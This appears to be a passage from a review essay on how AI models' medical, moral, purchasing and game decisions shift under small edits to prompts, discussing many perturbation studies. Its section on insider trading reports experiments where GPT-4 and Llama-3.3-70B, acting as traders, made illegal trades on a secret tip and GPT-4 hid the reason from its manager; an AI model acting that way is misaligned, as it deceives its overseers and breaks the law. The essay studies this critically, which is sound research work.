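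The general claim about discretion is stronger than this evidence for it, because rules are written for ordinary cases. Legal Theory Blog's *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (2026) presents an article by Eric Alston and William Lehr that identifies three kinds of cases that force a judge to go beyond the existing law: those with facts that lawmakers did not foresee, those where the facts are clear but the legal standard is too imprecise to settle the outcome, and those where the judge must weigh values that have no common measure. The same blog's *Smuha on Poetic Justice and Generative AI* (2026) presents an article in which Nathalie Smuha argues that good judging requires certain human virtues as well as knowledge of the law. These arguments don't make a likeable defendant's appeal stronger, but they do mean that perfect scores on clear cases are weak evidence of performance on hard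 ones.

Chun and Elkins accept a similar limit. They chose loans, triage and grade appeals because they think rules should dominate there, and they warn that indifference to emotion may be undesirable in asylum cases or disability claims. Where the law allows exceptions, a harrowing story, such as an account of torture, may also be the evidence that one applies, and a model that ignores it has missed a decisive fact.

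### What a test of discretion needs

Good discretion is more than being moved by sympathy. A fair decision-maker should respond to facts that justify an exception and disregard charm, and an experiment that changes only how sympathetic someone seems can mix the two. In the refund example, the experimenter could vary how late the return is and how good the excuse is. An agent that balances the deadline against fairness might approve late returns at these rates:

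| | No excuse | Delayed flight | Hospital stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| **31 days** | 5% | 60% | 95% |
| **45 days** | 0% | 15% | 70% |
| **90 days** | 0% | 0% | 20% |

The later the return, the better the excuse has to be. A strict formalist would have zeros in every cell, and an agent that considered only the excuse would have three identical rows. Testing two degrees of lateness and two excuses could show that both matter, but more levels make it easier to see how the agent weighs one against the other. The experimenter should have a charming customer and a rude one give the same excuse, since the customer's manner should make no difference. They should also run the test with a prompt that mentions neither rules nor fairness, because the agent may otherwise follow whichever the prompt names, as the models in Katz and Zamir's experiments did.

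Such a table would show whether an agent balances, but not whether it strikes the right balance. Judging that requires a separate standard, such as the decisions of experienced managers who have seen the same cases. An agent makes a mistake if it refuses an exception the managers agree on, but when they disagree there may be no correct answer to score against. The University of Chicago Law School reports that Posner said in his lecture he would want a human to decide such close calls, so that people could argue about the decision. Perturbation tests cannot settle this question of who should have the power to decide.

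## Experiments on medical, moral and financial judgment

Medical guidelines don't specify exactly which worried patients need an appointment, and people disagree about when it is right to break a promise. In such cases, a model's decision depends on the weight it gives each fact. Its decisions are less stable than in Chun and Elkins's loan and triage cases, where written thresholds determined the answer, and it is harder to say which edits should leave the decision unchanged.

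### Typos and tone in patients' messages

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, edited about 200 messages in which patients ask for medical advice. Some came from Reddit and the others from invented records of cancer patients. After removing cases that involved sex-specific conditions, the researchers made nine versions of each message:

- two changed gender, by swapping or removing the words that indicated it
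- two changed tone, by adding uncertain phrases such as "I think" and "maybe", or "colourful" ones such as "oh god" and "really"
- five changed the typing, by adding typos, extra spaces or exclamation marks, or by putting everything in capitals or lower case.

GPT-4, Llama-3-70B, Llama-3-8B and the medical model Palmyra-Med replied to every version three times. Llama-3-8B then recorded whether each reply advised the patient to manage at home, see a clinician, or have a test or referral.

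All nine edits changed the self-care advice more often than rerunning the original message did. The excess ranged from 5.4 percentage points for capitals to 12.9 for colourful language, which the paper summarises as 7 to 9 percent. MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* describes this as an increase in advice to self-manage, but the figure counts changes in both directions. Switches towards self-care rose by about 5 points, and switches that were wrong by the standard of clinicians' answers rose by about 4. Overall accuracy did not change, so the edits must have corrected about as many answers as they spoiled, but a patient wrongly advised to stay at home could still be harmed.

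After most edits, the models more often changed their advice to women than to men about whether to see a clinician, and more often wrongly told women not to go. They changed their self-care advice more often for men, but still made more of the dangerous errors with women. When extra spaces were added to the text, the models made about 7 percent more errors for women than for men. Gourabathina and colleagues found similar gaps when they removed the gender markers and grouped patients by the gender that each model guessed.

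Some of the edits may have changed more than the researchers intended. In the paper's example of removing gender, the original patient is a woman, but the edited record lists her as male. In the example of extra spaces, the word "male" appears twice in the middle of the message. This is probably a typesetting fault, but it is worth checking because the 7 percent gap between women and men comes from that edit. The colourful messages were also 10 to 15 percent longer than the originals, and the study had no control messages of matching length.

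In a second experiment, models diagnosed 1,333 cases, most of them from medical exam questions. Each of seven edits lowered accuracy by 5 to 9 points, and swapping the patient's gender lowered it about as much as changing all the text to lower case. Because such different edits had similar effects, the models may be reacting to any departure from the original text. They could have memorised some of these questions in training, though the study didn't test this.

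### Whether uncertain language is cosmetic

In the paper's example of uncertain language, "I've developed a rash" becomes "I think I've developed a rash". This makes little difference for a rash, since the patient can look again, but "I think I passed out" is a different report from "I passed out", and a good doctor would ask what happened. The models could also ask for more information, but the three yes-or-no labels could not record whether they did. Colourful language can also change the meaning of a report, because words such as "really" and "very" can make a symptom sound more severe.

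But this doesn't excuse the models' advice. If strong language signals a worse symptom, it should lead to more care, yet the colourful messages produced the largest rise in switches towards self-care, at 6.5 points. It is less clear whether uncertain language should lead to more care or less. An experimenter could test this by hedging the symptom in one version and an unimportant detail in another, then asking clinicians who have not seen the original what they would advise.

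*The MedPerturb Dataset*, from the same research group at MIT, comes closest to this. It contains 800 versions of clinical cases. Four models much like those in the first study judged each version, as did three medical students from a group of 36. Students are a weaker standard than experienced doctors. The study concludes that changes in gender and tone affected the models more than the students, while the students reacted more to cases that GPT-4 had turned into conversations or summaries.

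The evidence for the first half of that conclusion is weak. The models almost never recommended self-care and almost always recommended a test or referral, so the researchers measured stability by mutual information, which is how much the decision on the original case reveals about the decision on the edited one:

*I* = Σ P(*a*, *b*) log₂ [P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*)P(*b*))].

Here *a* is the original decision, *b* is the decision after the edit, and the sum covers every combination of the two. A decision that hardly varies carries little information. A model that recommends self-care in 2 percent of cases and never changes a decision scores only 0.14 bits. Students who recommend it in 40 percent of cases and reverse a tenth of their decisions, equally in both directions, score about 0.5 bits. The students would look more stable by this measure, even though only they changed any decisions.

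For the conversations and summaries, the researchers instead counted changed decisions, and the students' decisions changed about 20 percent more than the models' did. This measure has the opposite bias, because a model that nearly always gives the same answer will rarely change it. No student saw two versions of the same case, so the students' figure also includes ordinary disagreement between people.

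But disagreement can't explain why the students recommended self-care over 30 percent more often with summaries than with the original cases. They may have been right to do so, because GPT-4 had played both doctor and patient in the conversations, and the summaries could have left out any symptom the doctor didn't ask about. If the summaries did omit symptoms, the models' recommendations stayed steady because the models failed to account for the missing information.

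### Medical advice from newer models

The models in both studies were already old by 2026. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) repeated the three triage questions with physicians and five other models, and found larger effects. Changes in tone lowered accuracy by an average of 18.5 points for Qwen, 15.4 for DeepSeek, 10.9 for GPT-4o and 8.2 for Llama. In the worst case for GPT-4o, colourful language cut its accuracy on whether a patient needed a visit from 95.3 to 73.6 percent. Gender edits had smaller effects, lowering accuracy by 2.2 points for Llama and 3.3 for MedGemma, a medical model. The study describes trained clinicians as unaffected by these surface features, which supports treating the edits as cosmetic. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these results don't show how the leading models of late 2026 would behave.

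*This Treatment Works, Right?* (Yun, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested eight somewhat newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers gave the models summaries of clinical trials and asked about the same treatment either positively ("Does X work for Y?") or negatively ("Does X not work for Y?"). Both replies should draw the same conclusion because the trials are the same.

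Replies to the two framings agreed 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 76.2 percent for two replies to the same positive question. The framing therefore accounts for about 4 points of disagreement, while almost 24 points occurred even when the question was unchanged. Some of that baseline disagreement may come from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which judged what each reply concluded. The framing effect was statistically significant, and every model showed some loss of agreement.

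The effect was larger in longer conversations. In four-message exchanges, agreement between two conversations fell from 78.4 percent when they had the same framing to 70.7 percent when they had opposite framings. The fall for single questions was 3 points. The user in the longer exchanges also mentioned a friend's good or bad experience and announced a decision about the treatment, so the models faced more pressure to agree with the user as well as a different framing.

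Asking in plain language, such as "womb cancer" instead of "uterine carcinosarcoma", did not measurably lower agreement or change the effect of framing. Yun and colleagues suggest that giving the models the same trials in each case may have kept their answers steady. They did not test this by asking the questions without the trials.

### Moral choices under added pressure

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) compares 22 models with ordinary people, since moral dilemmas have no experts equivalent to doctors in medicine. The study used 302 dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule. In one, a gang has kidnapped hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. The researchers applied up to three edits to each dilemma. One spells out the good that breaking the rule would do, another describes the victims' suffering vividly,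 and the third replaces strangers with family or friends.

The researchers asked the model about each version 60 times, using three question formats, both orders of the options and ten repeats of each combination. From the answers they estimated *p*, the probability that the model would break the rule, and they measured an edit's effect as the shift in *p* from the original version. For people, *p* is the share who chose to break the rule. The survey had 132 participants and 20 dilemmas, and each participant saw only one version of each dilemma.

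Nearly every model moved towards breaking the rule, usually by 5 to 15 points. Enabling step-by-step reasoning made little difference to GPT-5.1, whose three shifts were between 3 and 6 points with or without it. People also moved towards breaking the rule, by 12.2 points when the victims were close to them, 10.5 when the suffering was vivid and 8.3 when the benefits were explicit. On average the models showed the opposite order, with the largest shift for explicit benefits. This difference may not be real, because the intervals for people overlap widely (5 to 19 points for relationships and 4 to 13 for benefits) and the survey covered only a small part of the dilemmas behind the models' averages.

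Sauter and Schirmer also tested whether the dilemmas that shifted people's answers most were the ones that shifted the models' answers most. The correlations ranged from −0.33 to 0.61. With 20 dilemmas, a correlation has to reach about 0.45 to be statistically significant, and only 6 of the 66 did. About 33 people answered each version, so the shift in a single dilemma has a standard error of around 12 points, as large as the average shift. Noise of that size would hide a good deal of real agreement, so these results don't prove that models and people respond to different things.

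In individual dilemmas, people held steady when the choice already seemed settled, as with routine institutional decisions or obvious wrongdoing, and when an edit only stated the obvious, such as that victims in a life-and-death crisis were frightened. Models often shifted in these cases. In a dilemma about banning a controversial social media user, a mention of "sleepless nights and anxiety" completely reversed the choice of some GPT and Claude models. When the dilemma included an order, such as the military telling a soldier to stand down while civilians were in danger, the edits changed people's choices a lot but hardly changed the models'.

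Sauter and Schirmer conclude that models often fail to pick out the morally important features as people do. Part of the contrast could be a ceiling effect in people, since a model that started out more cautious has more room to change its answers. Even so, the models' greater caution is itself a disagreement with people.

The study has no cosmetic control, as its authors acknowledge. The edits about benefits and suffering add 10 to 12 words to a dilemma of about 36, so some of the shift could come from the extra text. The edits about relationships add only one or two words and had the smallest average effect on the models. The study also has no edit that gives a reason to keep the rule. If a model also became more willing to kill the gang's leader on learning that he had small children, its shifts would have little to do with the moral content of the edits.

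Some of the shifts are reasonable. In the edited hostage dilemma, killing the leader could also prevent further crimes by the gang, which is a new benefit as well as a new emphasis. That benefit should matter to someone who judges actions by their results, but not to someone who thinks killing is always wrong.

### An earlier pronoun about someone else

Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, used a much smaller edit whose irrelevance is easier to defend. They asked five small open models to choose "he" or "she" to fill the gap in sentences such as this:

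> The mechanic called to inform the customer that BLANK had completed the repair.

The missing pronoun refers to the mechanic, whose gender is unknown. In other versions, the mechanic had called about "his car" or "her car" in an earlier sentence. That pronoun refers to the customer, so it does not indicate the mechanic's gender.

Without the earlier sentence, four of the five models tended to follow stereotypes about who does which job. Adding that sentence made the customer's pronoun the best predictor of the answer in most models, and the link with stereotypes weakened or disappeared. Most models tended to repeat the customer's gender. Unrelated sentences without pronouns had smaller effects, so the extra text alone does not explain the result. In a further analysis, the earlier pronoun's influence went beyond simple repetition for 19 to 52 percent of sentence pairs, depending on the model.

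The models had no good reason to choose either pronoun, and an irrelevant cue can easily change a decision when nothing else favours one side. The earlier pronoun had an especially strong effect on OpenAI's GPT OSS 20B, the model with the least initial bias. Kumar and colleagues did not compare the models with people, who may also carry over a pronoun they have just read. The result still casts doubt on tests of gender bias that use isolated sentences, because adding one sentence can replace the bias they measure with a different one.

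### Insider trading and the name of the company

*Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, 2023) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 acted as a trader for a struggling company. A colleague passed on a tip about a secret merger and warned that management would be unhappy if they found out. GPT-4 often made the illegal trade and then hid the reason from its manager. The rate of illegal trades changed considerably when the researchers varied the pressure on the company, the instructions about breaking the law and the risk of being caught.

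The trade is illegal regardless of the pressure or the risk of being caught. Both factors matter to someone weighing profit against punishment, so it makes sense that a model would respond to them, even though doing so is bad behavior.

Later researchers kept those facts but wrote 36 variants of the scenario with different names, punctuation, layout or wording, and ran each one 300 times on seven models. Changing only the company's name greatly changed the rate of illegal trades in Llama-3.3-70B.

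| Company name | Illegal trades by Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|
| Phoenix Asset Management | 88.3% |
| WhiteStone Inc (original) | 77.3% |
| Granite Capital | 53.0% |
| Meridian Partners | 43.0% |

The gap between the highest and lowest rates is 45 points, with a standard error of 3.4. Picking out the extremes exaggerates a gap, but if the names made no difference, chance would typically separate the extremes by only about 6 points. The researchers also ran the original scenario six times, with 300 trials each time, and found far less variation. It is unclear what the model responded to. One guess is that it associated "Phoenix" with recovery from ruin, which suits a company facing bankruptcy, but that association would not justify breaking the law.

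Changes of wording had even larger effects. Three models' rates of illegal trading rose from zero under one version to between 70 and 88 percent under another. These results are harder to interpret, because a full rewrite changes many things at once, including some that matter to a trader. In the original, a merger is coming and the stock "will skyrocket". In one rewrite, the company is about to announce a major acquisition and its stock "should jump significantly". The second prediction is weaker, and also less believable, because an acquiring company's shares often fall.

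GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 4 never made the illegal trade. That is good behaviour, but it may be a floor effect, and it is weak evidence of whether names and wording influence these models in closer decisions. A positive control would make the same tip public, so that the trade became legal. If the models still refused, they might be avoiding anything that resembles the scenario rather than applying the law. Raising the pressure, as Scheurer and colleagues did, would show how firm the refusal is.

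The scenario's fame also complicates the results. The four models that broke the law did so more often with the published wording than on average across the variants. The researchers had expected the reverse, because developers might have trained their models to behave well in a well-known test. They suggest that the original contains cues that people don't notice, or that models have read about the experiment and imitate the behaviour it describes. A simpler explanation is that scenarios often become well known because they produced striking results, which creates the selection bias that Järviniemi and colleagues warn about.

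If changing a company's name can move the rate by 45 points, comparing one high-pressure prompt with one low-pressure prompt is weak evidence about pressure, because the difference could come from incidental wording. This doesn't refute the 2023 results, since GPT-4 may have been less sensitive to such changes than Llama-3.3-70B. A stronger test would include a high-pressure and a low-pressure version of every variant and measure the difference within each pair.

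### What predicts a stable decision

The size of an edit is a poor predictor of how much a model's decisions change. Colourful language and full rewrites had large effects, but so did a single company name or pronoun. Newer models are not always more stable. In the moral dilemmas, newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic shifted less than their predecessors, while newer Llama and DeepSeek models shifted more.

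In all three fields, how close a decision was before the edit better predicts whether it changes. In Gourabathina and colleagues' study, the four models agreed with one another least about self-care, which suggests that those decisions were the closest. The edits changed self-care advice by 7.3 points more than the noise floor, compared with 2.8 for clinic visits and 3.2 for tests and referrals. In the moral dilemmas, models that more often started between 40 and 60 percent also reversed their choices more often. In the trading scenario, the models that started at zero stayed there. Written rules may produce stable decisions partly because a clear threshold leaves few close decisions. *Same Facts, Different Updates* compared medical allocations made with and without an earlier answer in view, and found that the way a model receives the facts can also matter.

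How undecided a model is at the start does not fully explain how often its choices reverse. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 were rarely undecided about the original moral dilemmas, but they often reversed their choices when an edit added suffering or explicit benefits. Unlike a typo or a company's name, those additions are reasons to change a choice. To compare the three fields fairly, researchers would need cases on which the model starts out equally undecided, and they would need to test each case with both a decisive and a cosmetic edit.

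## Experiments on choices among products and on altered games

Purchases and games come with prices and payoffs, so an experimenter who knows the agent's goal can often calculate whether and how much a fact should affect its choice. The goal matters because always buying the cheapest kettle, for example, suits a customer who wants to save money but not one who wants a kettle that lasts. Several of these experiments gave the agent only a vague goal, which makes their results harder to judge.

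### Editing the pages of a shop

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) presents ABxLab, a program that sits between an agent and a website. When the agent opens a page, ABxLab fetches it, edits its code and passes the edited version to the agent. The edit might change a price or add a sentence under the product's name. The agent then scrolls, clicks or changes tabs, and the process repeats until the agent puts a product in the cart or has taken ten actions. Experimenters can therefore run tests on an existing site without building a copy.

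The researchers tested 17 models in a simulated shop. Each agent had two products open in separate tabs and had to add the "best" one to the cart. The products in each of the 50 pairs came from the same category, with ratings within 10 points of each other on a 100-point scale and prices within 50 percent. ABxLab added one of ten labels to the first product, the second or neither. Some labels were favourable, such as "This product is a best seller!", and others unfavourable, such as a warning that the product could not be returned. The researchers counted an unfavourable label as a favourable one for the other product. They then repeated the test with pairs that had equal ratings, and again after ABxLab had made the prices equal too.

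The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a product's chance of selection, for six of the models and for 30 people who made the same choices.

| | Higher rating | Lower price | Lower price, equal ratings | Label | Label, equal ratings and prices | Seen first, equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 20.4 | 37.2 | 55.9 | −23.5 |
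| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.8 | 33.8 | 75.1 | 31.2 | 55.8 | −47.4 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 75.5 | 13.4 | 53.3 | −5.1 |
| o3 | 77.6 | 15.2 | 83.3 | 7.7 | 48.4 | −4.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.7 | 30.2 | 93.2 | 1.4 | 9.7 | −12.8 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 2.9 | −0.9 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 92.7 |
| People | 5.0 | 9.4 | – | 9.9 | – | – |

OpenAI's o3 seems to have compared ratings first, then prices if the ratings were equal, and then labels if the prices were also equal. GPT-5 showed a similar pattern. When ABxLab made the prices equal, products that had originally been cheaper lost their advantage, so the models were responding to the price itself rather than to other features of those products.

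GPT-4.1 Nano almost always chose the product it saw first. The labels didn't affect its choices, but neither did price or rating, so its invariance to labels is the rigid kind. Among the other 17 models, position mattered most when the products had equal ratings and prices. In that case it had a significant effect on 13 models, 12 of which favoured the product they saw second.

Cherep and colleagues call these effects strong biases, which is fair for position but less clearly so for the rest. If two kettles have the same rating and price, any small point in favour of one should settle the choice, so a label that shifts choices by 50 points in a tie may still carry very little weight. For example, with equal ratings and prices, "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" raised the chance of selection by 58 points for goods such as chocolate and by 49 points for durable goods such as mirrors. Few people need a second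 mirror, but getting one free is still a reason to prefer that offer to an otherwise identical one.

The size of a difference hardly mattered, which is a better sign of a problem. Once a product was clearly cheaper, lowering its price further had little effect. An agent that treats a saving of $2 much like a saving of $20 could cost a customer money, because it may give up the larger saving for a slightly better rating.

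The comparison with people is weak. Among people, only the effect of labels was statistically significant, and the participants were not spending their own money, so they may not have compared the products carefully. They also had their own tastes, whereas the agents read only text and knew only that the customer wanted the best product, so it was natural for the agents to rely on the rating. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe later work in which edits to product photographs also shifted the choices of people and of models that can process images.

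### Choosing for a customer with stated preferences

In a further test, Cherep and colleagues told six models what the user wanted. When the prompt said that the user didn't trust expert recommendations, the labels lost nearly all their effect. When it said that the user highly valued such recommendations, the models followed the label almost every time and largely ignored price and rating. When it said that the user had a tight budget, price dominated the models' choices in the same way.

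These results show that the models can change how much weight they give each product attribute to suit a goal. They may also adjust too far, since a customer on a tight budget still cares whether the kettle works. But no one can calculate the right choice from "tight budget" alone, because it doesn't specify how much quality the customer would give up to save a dollar.

An experimenter could instead state the exchange rate between price and rating. Suppose the customer will pay up to $5 more for each extra ten points of rating, and one kettle costs $30 with a rating of 80. A kettle with a rating of 90 is then worth buying at $34 but not at $38. Raising its price from $34 to $38 is a decisive change, while raising it from $38 to $42 should not change the decision. An agent that always puts the rating first would buy the better-rated kettle at all three prices.

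### What a place in the list is worth

*Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (Baig, Gillani and Ali, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment in which 12 models each made 3,024 choices among five invented hotels, with the hotels' features and order drawn at random. The prompts used nine wordings and described three kinds of traveller: a family on a budget, an environmentally conscious couple and a business traveller. A model that ignored every feature would recommend each of the five hotels 20 percent of the time. The AMCEs, averaged over the models, were as follows.

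| Feature | Change in chance of recommendation (points) |
|---|---|
| Top guest rating | +31.6 |
| High price | −30.0 |
| Environmental certificate | +11.6 |
| Many reviews | +8.3 |
| Part of a chain | −1.8 |
| Management replies to reviews | +0.1 |

Relying on the number of reviews is sensible because a high rating from thousands of guests is more trustworthy than the same rating from ten. An equivalence test supported the finding that management replies had almost no effect.

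First place in the list was worth about $12 a night on average. Researchers calculate such a figure by dividing the effect of position by the effect of one dollar. For example, if first place raised a hotel's chance of being chosen by 3 percentage points and each extra dollar lowered it by 0.25 points, the two effects would cancel out at $12. A dollar figure is easier to judge than a change in percentage points because it shows what the traveller could lose. The figure varied widely between models, and in one it was about ten times as large. The order was random, so position should not have affected the choice. But a model has no way to detect this, and many real sites list the result they rank highest first.

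Baig and colleagues conclude that the models give environmental certificates more weight than people do. Part of the difference may come from the mix of travellers, because one of the three, a couple, wanted an environmentally friendly hotel. If the certificate added 25 points for the couple and 5 for each of the others, the average would be 11.7, close to the published figure, even though the models would be roughly following each traveller's wishes. The certificate's effect was largest for the couple, and price mattered most for the budget family, so the models did adapt to the customer. Most of the models were old or small by 2026, and the reasons they gave only partly matched these weights.

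### A game with hidden values

In a real shop, nobody knows exactly how much a recommendation is worth. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026) avoided this problem in *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* by using a game that psychologists had already used to study people. A nudge is a change in how options are presented, such as selecting one in advance, that tends to influence choices without removing any option.

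The player sees a table with baskets as columns and prizes as rows. The prizes have different values, which always add up to 30 points, and each cell hides how many of that prize the basket contains, from 0 to 10. The player usually loses 2 points for each cell uncovered and can choose a basket at any time. Six prizes worth 17 points each add 102 points to a basket's total. Choosing at random earns 150 points on average, and the best possible strategy earns about 184.

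The researchers compared 14 models with the earlier human players, using three kinds of nudge.

- A default offered the basket with the most prizes in total, regardless of their value. People accepted it 88 percent of the time. GPT-4o, o3 Mini and two other models always accepted it.
- A suggestion recommended a random basket and revealed its largest number for free. People chose the basket 35 percent of the time when the suggestion came before they had picked one, and 25 percent when it came afterwards. Many models followed late suggestions 42 to 77 percent of the time, but o3 Mini did so only 7 percent of the time.
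- Highlighting made one row cheaper to uncover, at 1 point a cell instead of 3. When the highlighted prize was not the most valuable, people still looked there first 57 percent of the time, compared with 83 to 100 percent for many of the models.

GPT-5, o3 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did not differ significantly from people on any of the three, though the study did not test for equivalence.

As a positive control, the researchers ran a further test in which the game revealed six cells at the start, and they varied how useful those cells were. People's earnings rose from 163 points with random cells to 175 with the best ones, and GPT-5's rose from 172 to 180. GPT-4o Mini earned between 130 and 138 points whichever cells it saw. It accepted every default but gained nothing from better information, which suggests that it followed the nudge without weighing its value.

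The amount of reasoning also affected the choices. At its minimal reasoning setting, GPT-5 accepted 99 percent of defaults, while at its medium setting it accepted fewer than people did. The medium setting cost more than 100 times as much as the minimal one in the default test. A company that runs its shopping agent on the cheapest setting may therefore find it much easier to steer than published tests of the same model suggest.

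### When a suggestion is worth following

Cherep and colleagues describe most of the models as more sensitive to nudges than people are, but greater sensitivity is not always a mistake. Without a default, the models earned between 143 and 167 points searching for themselves. When offered a default, nearly all earned 175 to 179. Accepting every default was therefore a better policy than searching, and it scored at least as high as people did, at 175. To find out whether a model accepts defaults for a good reason, the researchers could make the worst basket the default in some games and show the model enough information to notice that the default is bad.

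Even the random suggestions carried some information. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025), an earlier version of the study, gives an example with two kinds of prize, worth 19 and 11 points, in which the suggestion reveals that basket 6 has eight of the first kind. Those eight are worth 152 points. The number of the second kind is unknown but averages a little under 5, so the whole basket is worth about 200 points, compared with 150 for a basket the player knows nothing about. If the eight prizes were worth 1 point each, the suggestion would matter much less. A sensible player should follow the suggestion much more often in the first case than in the second, and comparing the two would show whether a model uses the information in the suggestion.

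For similar reasons, it can make sense to follow early suggestions more often than late ones. The researchers point out that timing doesn't change the value of the suggested basket, but by the time a late suggestion arrives, the player has usually found a good alternative. It can also make sense to look first at a highlighted row that isn't the most valuable. If the prizes are worth 1, 13 and 16 points, checking the 13-point row for 1 point may be better than checking the 16-point row for 3, while the 1-point row is hardly worth checking. Still, the overall results suggest many models followed suggestions badly, because most earned only 137 to 166 points with them, while people earned at least 171.

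A simple calculation shows how much a label on a product should count. Suppose that 60 percent of good kettles are best sellers but only 30 percent of bad ones are, and that a shop has one of each. If only one carries the label, the odds that it is the good one are

(0.6 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.3) = 3.5,

or a probability of 78 percent. An agent with nothing else to go on should choose the labelled kettle every time, even though it will be wrong in 22 percent of cases. If any seller can add the label at will, good and bad kettles will carry it equally often, and the label should have no effect. An agent therefore has to consider who wrote the label. This could become more important as sellers adapt to machine customers. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, found that product listings on Etsy have contained more information that machines can use in choosing since ChatGPT appeared.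 More usable information can help an agent, but a seller who knows which phrases agents respond to also has a reason to use them when they aren't true.

The distinction between informative and uninformative cues may explain why reasoning weakened one nudge but not the other in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 3,600 agents running on newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each bought six groceries from a test shop with two products in each category. Without a nudge, they chose the target product about half the time, as the design ensured. When the shop had already selected it, they kept it 92 percent of the time without reasoning and 86 percent with a lot of reasoning. When a label said that it had the highest customer satisfaction, they chose it 96 percent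 of the time without reasoning and 98 percent with a lot of reasoning.

Halimeh and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes agents less vulnerable to defaults and more vulnerable to customer satisfaction labels. But a careful shopper would also rely more on the label and less on the default, because the label is evidence about quality, while the shop may have preselected a product simply because it wants to sell it. The 86 percent is still high, but it isn't clear that following the default harmed the customer, because the agents had no stated preferences and the products differed little. A test with a clearly worse product as the default would be more informative.

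### Treats and practical purchases

Information about the customer can also be hard to separate from wording that should not matter. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (September 2026), Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov asked 12 models to choose between a standard and a premium version of each of 100 products. A sentence before each question presented the purchase as either a treat, such as a small reward the customer had earned, or a practical matter, such as an ordinary purchase made for no special reason. The two versions and their prices stayed the same.

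Every model chose the premium product more often when the purchase was a treat, and on average the rate more than doubled. The researchers compared the models with a theory of how people make such choices. If the premium product has quality *q*₁ and price *p*₁, and the standard one has *q*₀ and *p*₀, a customer buys the premium product when

*α*Q(*q*₁ − *q*₀) > *α*P(*p*₁ − *p*₀),

where *α*Q and *α*P are the weights on quality and price. According to the theory, thinking of a purchase as a treat raises the weight on quality relative to price. To test this, the researchers varied the price and quality of the premium product and measured how strongly ten of the models reacted. Only 26 percent of the combinations of model and cue showed both expected changes, namely more attention to quality and less to price. The models therefore made choices like those people make without consistently changing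 their weights in the same way.

Neither model size nor reasoning reliably reduced the effect. It was about three times as strong in the largest Gemma 3 model as in the smallest, but weaker in the larger Qwen 3 models than in the smaller ones. Reasoning increased the effect in two of the four Qwen models and did not reduce it in the others. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, two of the strongest models in the study, showed a larger average effect than the largest Qwen 3 model.

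Sun and colleagues suggest that the models may be using the cues to infer what the user wants, and their results fit this explanation well. The cue about deserving a treat had the largest effect, raising the rate of premium choices by 248 percent. It is close to an explicit statement that the customer is willing to spend more. Paying with a gift card instead of a bank account had the smallest effect, 36 percent. That cue reveals little about the customer's taste, and the customer would keep any money left on the card. If the explanation is right, the strongest models may react more because they are better at inferring what people want, and the treat cue was closer to a decisive change than a cosmetic one.

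The gift-card effect is harder to defend. An experimenter could test it by also stating how much extra the customer will pay for better quality. Any remaining effect of the payment method would then be a mistake.

### A familiar game with new payoffs

Games allow a stricter test because the rules state the goal and the value of every outcome. In *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026) used the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The game is famous, so a model could play it from memory. The researchers kept the names of the moves but changed the points, and told the models to maximise their score.

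| Your move | Original, other cooperates | Original, other defects | Altered, other cooperates | Altered, other defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 4 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Defect | 6 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

In a single round of the original game, defecting is always better, since it earns 6 rather than 4 against a cooperator and 2 rather than 1 against a defector. In the altered game, defecting is still better against a defector, but cooperating is better against a cooperator. If the other player cooperates with probability *q*, cooperating earns 6*q* + (1 − *q*) on average and defecting earns 4*q* + 2(1 − *q*), so cooperating is better whenever *q* is above one third. A player who remembers only that one should defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma will therefore often choose badly in the altered game.

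Each match lasted 16 rounds, so cooperating can earn a player more points even in the original game if the other player would respond to defection by defecting too. Two players who always cooperate earn 64 points each in the original game and 96 each in the altered one, while two who always defect earn 32 each in either game. With the simplest prompt, the models earned these averages against copies of themselves.

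| Model | Original game | Altered game |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 96.0 |
| Mistral Large | 61.4 | 66.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.4 | 84.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with thinking | 32.0 | 68.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 36.8 | 43.8 |

The perfect scores in the first row are weak evidence that those models read the payoffs, because they always cooperated in both games and a fixed habit of cooperating would give the same result. Claude Sonnet 4's result is more informative because it cooperated much more under the new payoffs, as it should. The averages come from only five matches each and vary widely, so the size of the change is uncertain. R1 hardly changed, and it missed more than half of the available points in the altered game.

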